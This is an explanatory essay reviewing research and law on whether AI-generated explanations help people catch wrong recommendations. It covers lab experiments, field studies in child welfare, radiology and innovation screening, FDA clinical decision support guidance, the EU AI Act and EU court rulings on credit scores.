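The acceptance figures depend on the reader as well as the reasons, because someone who can already spot a bad answer will do well whatever appears beside it. Zhu and colleagues propose a measure that takes this into account. They call it error verifiability, meaning how well a justification lets a reader judge whether an answer is right. They calculate it in four steps:

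1. A reader judges each answer without the justification.
2. A reader judges each answer with the justification.
3. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgement was correct.
4. They take the share of correct judgements in each group when the justification was present, and average the four shares.

Suppose a manager reviews many recommendations this way. With the reasons, the manager catches 40% of the mistakes they had missed earlier and 80% of those they had caught, and accepts 70% of the good recommendations they had doubted and 95% of those they had accepted. Error verifiability is (0.40 + 0.80 + 0.70 + 0.95) ÷ 4, or about 0.71. A manager who accepted everything would score (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4, or 0.5, even if the agent were right 90% of the time.

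Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as the readers in most of their tests. To check whether the models could stand in for people, they had 19 students judge answers to 40 competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it, so the justifications did not help. Agreement between the students and the models was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers call this high, but people and models could still often react differently to the same reasons.

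Making a model more accurate didn't make its mistakes easier to catch. In one model family, training raised accuracy on school arithmetic by up to 56 percentage points while error verifiability barely changed. After a training stage that taught the model to write answers people prefer, the share of previously missed mistakes that readers caught with the justification fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Across seven models, the most accurate also tended to have the lowest error verifiability. Strong models may make subtler mistakes, and more polished writing may also make mistakes harder to notice.

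Zhu and colleagues then rewrote the justifications without changing the answers. Numbered steps, formal wording and simpler language had inconsistent effects, but all three made the arithmetic mistakes harder to catch. Adding expressions of doubt to the least confident answers did little, because the models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

Adding outside information worked better. For maths, a model compared the justification with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised error verifiability by 0.024 to 0.083. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised error verifiability by 0.026 to 0.086. In the cleaning case, the company could run the agent several times and show the manager any run that recommended B instead of A.

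### Evidence within reach

The bids are also outside information, and the manager can read them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to review an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. Half of the verdicts were wrong. People could either use the verdict or decide that the claim needed more research.

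All three groups saw the AI's certainty as a percentage and could open two source documents on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, and the third got no explanation.

People used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to these rates, but it did affect how much people read. Among those with no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Only three of the 208 people opened none. In earlier research with links to outside websites, people opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. An agent should therefore show the relevant passage of a bid beside the score it supports, so the manager doesn't have to go to another page.

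Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the documents kept the explanations from causing overreliance. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because every group had the documents. In trial sessions, people concentrated on reading the documents and largely ignored the AI's output, so the researchers changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict, and added a five-minute limit.

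Readers can still misjudge evidence. The researchers removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a document was reliable. A bidder could exploit this by filling its brochure with statistics.

### Different layouts of the same reasoning

Designers can also rearrange an agent's reasoning without adding anything to it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people from university classes GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six layouts. They planted a single mistake in some of the solutions.

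| Layout | Preferred overall | Located the planted mistake | Saw a mistake in correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Several attempts and a vote | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

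Plain steps were the best layout for finding mistakes, while the most popular layout, a plan followed by the solution, was among the worst. Participants voted the series of smaller problems the best layout for locating errors, but it produced the most false alarms. The false-alarm rates are uncertain because each person judged each layout only once in this part of the study, and only some of those judgements concerned correct reasoning. The difference between 7.7% and 20.8% may reflect the answers of about three people. The results for locating mistakes are more convincing because the differences are much larger.

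*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared reasons written as text with the same information shown as a graph. In the graph, boxes contain the premises and conclusions, and coloured lines show which statements support or oppose others. The 204 participants worked on 15 puzzles, which were either logic problems in words or visual patterns. They answered each puzzle, read a language model's reasons in one of the two formats, and could then change their answer. In five puzzles, the reasons supported a wrong answer. The system didn't state a recommendation separately from the reasons.

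On the word puzzles, people who saw the graph followed the wrong reasons 14 percentage points less often overall and 20 points less often on hard puzzles. On the visual puzzles, they rejected right answers 19 points more often and corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes. A likely explanation is that each box in a word puzzle's graph contains a step the reader can check, whereas for a visual puzzle the reader has to translate the boxes back into shapes.

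People found the graph less satisfying on the word puzzles, where it helped, and more satisfying on the visual ones, where it did harm. Choosing a supplier is closer to a word puzzle, so a graph might help the manager catch a faulty step. But the benefit in the word puzzles appeared mainly among people who enjoy hard thinking. It was also small, because each person saw only five misleading sets of reasons, so 14 points is less than one puzzle per person.

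### People who prefer not to see the reasons

In most of these experiments, the reasons appeared automatically. At work, a manager may have to open them, and may have a motive not to. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) tested this situation with real loans of $10,000 from a private US lender. Participants acted as loan officers and could use an AI's predictions of which borrowers were likely to default.

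When explanations showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would make the most profit. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance weakened when Chan described the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details. Participants therefore seem to have been avoiding possible evidence of discrimination, and not just extra reading.

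*Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of a December 2025 version of the research, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. In a version of the experiment that drew attention to fairness, people whose bonuses depended on repayment were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than people with neutral pay.

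A purchasing manager whose bonus depends on savings may have a similar motive to avoid the reasons. If the agent recommends a cleaning firm because it pays very low wages, the manager may prefer to see only the recommendation. Chan argues in Harvard Business Review that companies can't leave the use of explanations entirely to individuals who have incentives not to know. A decision record could log whether the manager opened the reasons, but this wouldn't prove that the manager read them.

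A second experiment found that people can also undervalue explanations without any such motive. An AI had labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation of whether the employment gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

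This news made the explanation more useful, because participants now had good reason to distrust the label if the gap was responsible for it. But the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers explained the logic to them.

This explanation differs from the reasoning in Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring task because it isolates one fact that the AI's answer may depend on. Suppose the agent marks firm B down because it had no contracts for a year, and the manager knows that B closed that year after a flood. The manager can see exactly where that knowledge matters from a sentence such as "B lost two points for the missing year", but not from a general argument for A.

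### Models as reviewers of reasons

A company could also have another model review the reasons, since a model has no bonus that could bias its review. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 19 restaurant recommendations, each of which either met all of the customer's requirements or broke exactly one. Each model was given the options, extracts from customer reviews and the recommendation, which it had to accept or reject. When the recommendation broke a requirement, one of the extracts always revealed this.

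The researchers varied what they told reviewers about how the recommending agent had done its work. Some reviewers saw no account, and others saw a four-step summary or a detailed check of every requirement. In the most elaborate version, reviewers also read that the agent had re-examined a particular requirement and confirmed that it was met. When the recommendation was bad, it broke this requirement, so the statement was false.

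To analyse the 4,551 judgements, the researchers separated a reviewer's ability to distinguish good advice from bad (sensitivity) from its readiness to reject (criterion):

sensitivity = z(share of bad advice rejected) − z(share of good advice rejected)

criterion = −½ × [z(share of bad advice rejected) + z(share of good advice rejected)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, 98% becomes about 2 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer that rejects 84% of bad advice and 16% of good advice has a sensitivity of about 2 and a criterion of 0. A reviewer that rejects 98% of bad advice and 50% of good advice also has a sensitivity of about 2, but its criterion is −1. If half of the advice is bad, the first reviewer is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, because the second rejects advice too readily, even though it distinguishes good advice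 from bad about as well as the first.

Elaborate accounts made the models more inclined to reject recommendations. The models rejected at least 99% of bad recommendations at every level of detail. But when no labels linked the review extracts to restaurants, the models also rejected 39% of good recommendations when they saw no account and 60% when they saw a detailed one. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell good recommendations from bad, stayed about the same, while their criterion shifted towards rejection, from −0.94 to −1.59.

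The effect of the accounts varied widely between models. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of good recommendations with no account and 96% with the most elaborate one. The rates for two Claude models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen3-Next-80B's stated confidence did not help identify its errors, averaging about 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected good advice and 95 when it correctly accepted it.

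With the most elaborate account, labelling each extract with the restaurant it described reduced wrongful rejections by 21 to 32 percentage points in the three most affected models. Those models still became more suspicious as the accounts grew longer. A purchasing agent should therefore attach the bidder's name to every passage it passes to a reviewer, and a company could withhold the agent's account of its own diligence.

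Out of 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, giving a detailed account instead of none prevents about seven misses and causes 105 more wrongful rejections. The extra suspicion is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection. Chen, Zheng and colleagues did not test hidden faults, because the disconfirming extract was always on the screen. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether a reviewer would notice that Supplier D was never included in the comparison.

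### Which reasons help people reject bad advice

The most useful reasons gave readers a way to test the recommendation. Readers can spot possible faults from arguments against it, a source passage shown beside it, or disagreement between repeated runs. A fluent defence of the chosen option gives them less to test, even when it is long or well organised.

The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the remedies. The hiring experiment had 752 people and a preregistered plan, whereas the test of two-sided arguments had only 25 people. The fact-checking experiment didn't vary access to evidence, and the gains from outside checks came from tests with models as readers. A company could reasonably show the manager the best case against A, with links to the bids, but it should measure whether this catches more mistakes before relying on it.

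User ratings can't replace that measurement. People preferred layouts that hid mistakes, gave low ratings to graphs that helped them, and felt best informed by arguments written after the fact. A developer who keeps whichever explanations users like most could end up with an agent that is more persuasive and harder to correct.

Most participants in these experiments were online workers or students, and their decisions usually affected nobody. A manager who will be using the cleaning firm for three years may check more carefully, or may have less time to check than a participant paid for a half-hour study. Errors were also unusually common, which may have kept people alert. Half of the answers were wrong in the exam and fact-checking experiments, and a third of the reasons were misleading in the graph experiment.

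Nearly all the tasks also had a right answer, unlike a choice between a cheap firm and a reliable one. For that kind of choice, counting how often the manager accepted the recommendation would mean little unless the manager had stated the company's priorities beforehand.

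## Recommending systems in use: field studies and legal requirements

People who use a recommending system at work may have years of training, and their decisions affect real patients, families or applicants. They can often check the original file as well as the AI's output. But they also have other cases waiting, so it isn't obvious whether they would catch more or fewer mistakes than participants in an experiment.

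### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of abuse or neglect, which means sending someone to investigate. They hear the caller's account and can search county records containing hundreds of facts about the people involved. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses those records into a risk score from 1 to 20. Some of the scores later turned out to be wrong, which allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to study how the workers had responded.

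For each child, one of the tool's two statistical models estimates the chance of removal from the home, and the other estimates the chance of a further report. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen also displays a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. The label is thus a strong recommendation despite its name, and a score shown without it is closer to information.

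The workers could inspect a great deal about the family, but the tool did not show the reasons for its score or the facts it had used. A technical fault also caused it to read some of those facts as zero when the family had something on record. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have produced, and most were still correct or nearly so.

The workers paid attention to the tool but didn't always follow it. They screened in about 45% of cases both before and after it arrived, but the mix of cases they chose changed. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%. However, they screened in only 66% of the cases that displayed the label, and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake.

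The workers were best at correcting the score when it was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for services in more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, which suggests that the workers were right to worry. When the score was too high, there was much less evidence that they corrected it, except at the very top of the scale.

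These results don't prove that the workers noticed the mistakes. A worker who ignored the score and judged from the call and the records would produce much the same pattern, because the correct score comes from those records. A zero was wrong only if the family had a history, so the fault affected families whose history a worker could look up. The "correct" score is also only the model's estimate, and nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families they never visited.

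De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers still had the original call and records, and that they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study couldn't test whether either factor mattered, because it analyzed past events rather than an experiment. People hired after the tool arrived might rely on it more. The researchers are also unsure whether explaining the tool's output would have helped. If the tool had displayed its inputs, a worker might have spotted the false zeros, or might have trusted the tidy display and stopped opening the records.

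A purchasing agent that can't open Supplier D's price list makes a similar mistake when it treats the missing information as if there were nothing to find. A manager might notice D by reading the folder, but may not think to do so if they have always used the agent to choose suppliers.

### Radiologists and results without reasons

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied how 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital dealt with individual AI results as they arrived. The AI tools helped to diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer and estimate children's bone age. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours in the departments, took notes on over 1,000 cases and conducted 33 interviews.

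The radiologists formed their own opinion first, then clicked to see the tool's result. None of the tools gave reasons. The results often contradicted the radiologists' opinions, which at first made the radiologists less certain.

Only the lung specialists regularly took the results into account. Their tool circles possible nodules, which are small lumps that may be cancer, on a CT scan. The scan is a stack of X-ray images through the body, so the radiologist can zoom in on the circled white dot and scroll through the neighbouring images. If the dot continues from one image to the next, it is probably a blood vessel, and if it stops abruptly, it may be a nodule. The radiologist can also change the contrast and look for the same dot in scans from earlier years. One radiologist checked three unexpected circles this way, dismissed one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

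Lebovitz and colleagues call such checks "AI interrogation practices", though the radiologists were examining the scan rather than the tool. They never found out why the tool had drawn a circle, and they didn't need to, because they could judge for themselves whether the circled area contained a nodule. The circle was highly verifiable, in the sense used for stated reasons, even though it showed nothing about how the tool worked.

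In the other two departments, the radiologists mostly ignored the tool or accepted its result without much thought. The type of image may partly explain the difference. A CT scan lets a radiologist view the same spot from more directions and at more depths than mammograms and ordinary X-rays do. An estimated bone age also doesn't point to one spot for the radiologist to examine.

Other explanations are possible because the departments differed in disease, tool and staff as well as images. The lung specialists valued their tool, but observation can't establish whether they checked its results because they valued it or came to value it by checking them. The study is also better evidence of how the radiologists worked and how confident they felt than of whether they diagnosed more patients correctly.

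Checking took extra time from people who were already overloaded. An AI purchasing agent can reduce that time by linking its scores to the bids, which shows a manager where to look, as the circle did for the radiologists.

### Screening real proposals with a language model

The two hospital departments that made little use of AI would naturally want the tool's output to come with an explanation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations in a field experiment. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, all real entries to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. They made 3,002 decisions in total, or about 13 each.

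Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. Adding the rationales increased agreement further but didn't improve decisions. Written explanations also made no meaningful difference to accuracy in the laboratory study *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026).

The 2025 paper reports that both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. According to Wright, a later version reports an improvement only from recommendations without rationales. The later version also found that the rationales led evaluators to reject more ideas that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. The researchers argue that evaluators read the rationale instead of checking the proposal, and so missed chances to overrule the model when it was wrong.

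Lane and colleagues found that evaluators were more likely to follow rationales that were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. Consistency is a poor guide to quality in a purchasing decision. Supplier A scored 9 for price and 5 for reliability, so an honest account of A has to be mixed. If an agent writes that a firm is weak on price, reliability and speed, the manager should check whether one bad impression has influenced all three scores.

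Wrongly rejecting an option is also harder to discover than wrongly choosing one. The company will notice if it hires A and A misses shifts. But if the agent wrongly talks the manager out of hiring D, nobody sees how D would have performed, so the agent's record looks better than it should.

Lane and colleagues compared groups under different conditions, so their study is stronger evidence about the AI's effect than either of the other two. Its weakness is that it judged quality by an expert panel's opinion of which ideas deserved to advance, and no one yet knows which will succeed. The researchers suspect that the rationales did the most damage to promising but unconventional ideas, which are also the ones that experts might misjudge.

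In this experiment, the options were fixed and the evaluators could read the proposals. None of the three studies tested whether staff notice when the system drops an option before they see it.

### US law: can the professional review the basis?

US law on medical software turns on the same question of whether the user can check the advice. A computer program that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, it must meet four conditions:

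1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern of measurements such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

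The third condition allows software to make recommendations, and the fourth exempts the software only if it can be inspected. The lung tool would fail the first condition because it analyses images, no matter how open it was. Software for patients or their families fails the third, because the law exempts only advice to professionals.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can use another approach that satisfies the law. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, replaced one issued on January 6 and only deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

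**Single recommendations.** Under the third condition, software may list or rank options, but it may not issue "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". Software that names a single option therefore falls outside the exemption. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, which is close to what MYCIN did in the 1970s.

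*The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, describes this as a relaxation that more explicitly permits single recommendations. The FDA has promised not to regulate such software rather than formally exempting it, which gives developers less security because the agency could change its mind.

The approach also has a weakness for recommending agents, because someone has to judge all the options to decide that only one is appropriate. An agent that dropped the alternatives too early will also present the remaining option as the only suitable one, so the doctor needs to see which options it rejected.

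**Time-critical use.** The FDA doesn't consider software for urgent decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It also cites automation bias, or overreliance on automated suggestions, which grows when people have to act quickly. The policy on single recommendations can apply to software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from ordinary medical information, but not if the software predicts trouble in the next 24 hours.

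According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth without changing its overall approach. The new placement makes more sense, because a ranked list is still a recommendation when a decision is urgent, but the doctor may not have time to check it. Covington also points out that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision becomes time-critical.

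**Disclosure.** The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling tell the professional:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients;
- which medical information it needs, why that information matters and how good it has to be;
- in plain language, how the method works, what data the developers relied on and how it performed in clinical studies;
- for each patient, the relevant facts and anything missing or unexpected in the data.

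The FDA's advice applies even if the method is a trade secret. The agency also warns against information overload, and suggests putting what matters most for the decision first and leaving further detail available.

Most of these items describe the software and would be the same for every patient. Only the last concerns the individual recommendation, although the FDA adds that explaining how the software applied its logic to the patient is helpful. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because the doctor can't find out which variables most influenced the advice. In the guidance, the FDA doesn't say how a developer should show that a list of such variables reflects what actually influenced the advice, which is hard to do for a language model.

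### Two ranked lists, one of them a device

Two of the FDA's examples are almost identical. In both, the software takes a patient's diagnosis and demographic details from the medical record, searches a database of clinical studies and returns a ranked list of authorised treatments to a doctor who has the time and training to assess the studies. The FDA exempts the program that ranks cancer drugs but classes the one that ranks treatments for depression as a device.

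| What the doctor can see | Cancer software | Depression software |
|---|---|---|
| Patient information used | Yes | Yes |
| Full reports of the studies | Yes | No |
| Studies that most closely match the patient | Yes | No |
| Warnings from the drug labels | Yes | No |

The cancer software also explains how it ranked the drugs, how it selected the studies and how strong each one is.

Suppose each program ranks a drug first for a 74-year-old patient because the drug did well in a large trial, but nobody in that trial was over 60. With the cancer software, the doctor can see that other studies match the patient more closely, open the trial report and find the age limit. The doctor may then prefer the second drug. With the depression software, the doctor knows that the program considered the patient's age but can't tell that the evidence for the top choice came from much younger people. The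 two rankings may be equally good or bad, but the programs differ legally because only the cancer software gives the doctor the means to find out.

The exempt program still discloses less than a full decision record would. The FDA doesn't ask that the program list the drugs it left out or show how small a change in the evidence would put another drug first, though a doctor could ask for both.

Although the depression software counts as a device, its maker can seek clearance to sell it, and the regulator then does some of the checking that the doctor can't. The law sensibly relies more on testing before sale when users can't inspect the advice themselves.

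### The EU AI Act: preparing a decision or influencing it

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to separating software that informs from software that recommends. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including selecting job applicants, assessing individuals' creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits. Developers and users of high-risk systems have extra duties.

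Article 6(3) provides an exception. A system for one of the listed uses isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of decisions. A developer can rely on this if the system does one of four kinds of work:

- a narrow procedural task;
- improving the result of something a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
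- a preparatory task for an assessment.

The Act's preamble lists indexing, searching, text processing and document translation as examples of preparatory work. These resemble the first two stages of automation, acquiring and analysing information, while ranking belongs to the third. The developer makes the initial judgement on whether the exception applies and must document that judgement.

The exception never covers a system that profiles people. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work or reliability.

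If a company uses an agent to choose between cleaning firms, the Act doesn't treat this as high-risk, because buying services from other companies isn't on the list. If the company decides to employ its own cleaner and uses an agent to assess the applicants, it is. Three versions of that agent show how the exception works:

1. The agent translates the applications and files them by date. This is preparatory work, so the exception should apply.
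2. The agent ranks the applicants or produces a shortlist. This influences the outcome and evaluates people, so the agent is high-risk.
3. The agent writes half a page on each applicant, including how reliable each one seems, and recommends nobody. It is a summarising agent, but it evaluates a personal quality, so it is probably profiling and therefore high-risk too.

The third result fits the evidence that summaries influence people's decisions. It also means a developer can't avoid the duties just by removing the ranking if the judgements stay in the text.

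Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The systems' instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article doesn't require disclosure of the weights behind each recommendation, so an organisation that wants them should require them in its contract.

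Article 14 requires a system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The article links this risk especially to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, so it treats summaries and recommendations alike on this point.

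Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, and they must consider that effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. There are exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A rejected job applicant could use it to learn that an agent had ranked them ninth and that the employer interviewed only the top five. It is less clear whether "the main elements" include the agent's criteria and weights.

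The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. An organisation planning around these duties should work from the Act as amended, because the 2024 text may give the wrong date.

### Two rulings on credit scores

EU data-protection law already gives people some of these rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) of December 7, 2023 made it much harder for companies to avoid this restriction by having an employee make the final decision.

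SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise, the applicant could get no explanation from the lender, which didn't calculate the score, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one because it didn't make the loan decision. Whether an output counts as a decision therefore depends on how much influence it has in practice, even if it is called information.

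The second ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) of February 27, 2025, dealt with what a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found the customer's credit too weak. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. It may be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

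A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret cannot automatically refuse to provide it. The company has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The ruling requires an explanation to be faithful, since it must describe what was "actually applied", and intelligible enough for an ordinary person to use. Stated reasons can lack either quality. The suggested statement about different data gives the reversal point for one customer, such as "with one fewer unpaid bill, you would have passed". A company can calculate this from a decision record, but it would need counterfactual tests for a language model that decides in prose.

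These rights belong only to individuals, so a cleaning company that loses a contract can't use the GDPR to demand the agent's reasoning. It would have to rely on purchasing rules or a lawsuit, as TRAX did.

### What the rules expect of staff

The FDA's fourth condition and Article 14 of the AI Act both assume that suitable people will review a recommendation if the system lets them. In the field studies, the amount of explanation people had did not reliably predict whether they did. The Allegheny workers had no explanation of the score, yet they resisted many wrong scores. The competition evaluators who had a full written rationale were less willing to overrule the model than those who had none.

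The studies support giving professionals access to the original evidence more than giving them a written rationale. The lung specialists and the child-welfare workers could both go back to that evidence, and in the FDA's cancer example, doctors can similarly consult the full study reports. A written rationale is easier to produce and could help a developer show that its system explains its output, but Lane and colleagues' results suggest that it may also make staff easier to mislead. A regulator that wants professionals to review recommendations should therefore prioritize access to the evidence over written rationales.

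The rules are weaker on giving people enough time to check recommendations. The FDA's examples of exempt software assume that the professional has "sufficient time and training", but the agency judges this from the software's intended use. A hospital can therefore buy exempt software and then allow its doctors three minutes per patient. Article 26 of the AI Act goes a little further by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give their overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, although an organisation that left overseers no time to check anything would find it hard to argue that it had supported them.

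Authority to disagree also depends on procedure. Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory label, and they still closed about a third of those cases without an investigation. But they investigated more than half of the cases that displayed the label by mistake. The extra step may have discouraged some correct overrides, though the study can't show how many. An employer makes agreeing with the agent easier than disagreeing by requiring a written justification only for rejecting its advice.

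The duty to explain a decision may be the hardest to meet. A child-welfare worker could have told a family what the caller said and what the records contained, but not why the tool gave them a score of 17. Article 86 requires the organisation that made the decision to explain the AI's role, so it needs the reasons for the tool's output from the developer before anyone complains. A decision record would supply much of this information.

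The SCHUFA test depends on whether staff draw strongly on a recommendation. An employer can't determine this only from how often staff agree with recommendations, and would also need to plant known faults in some closed cases and count how many the staff catch. None of these rules specifically requires an employer to do so.
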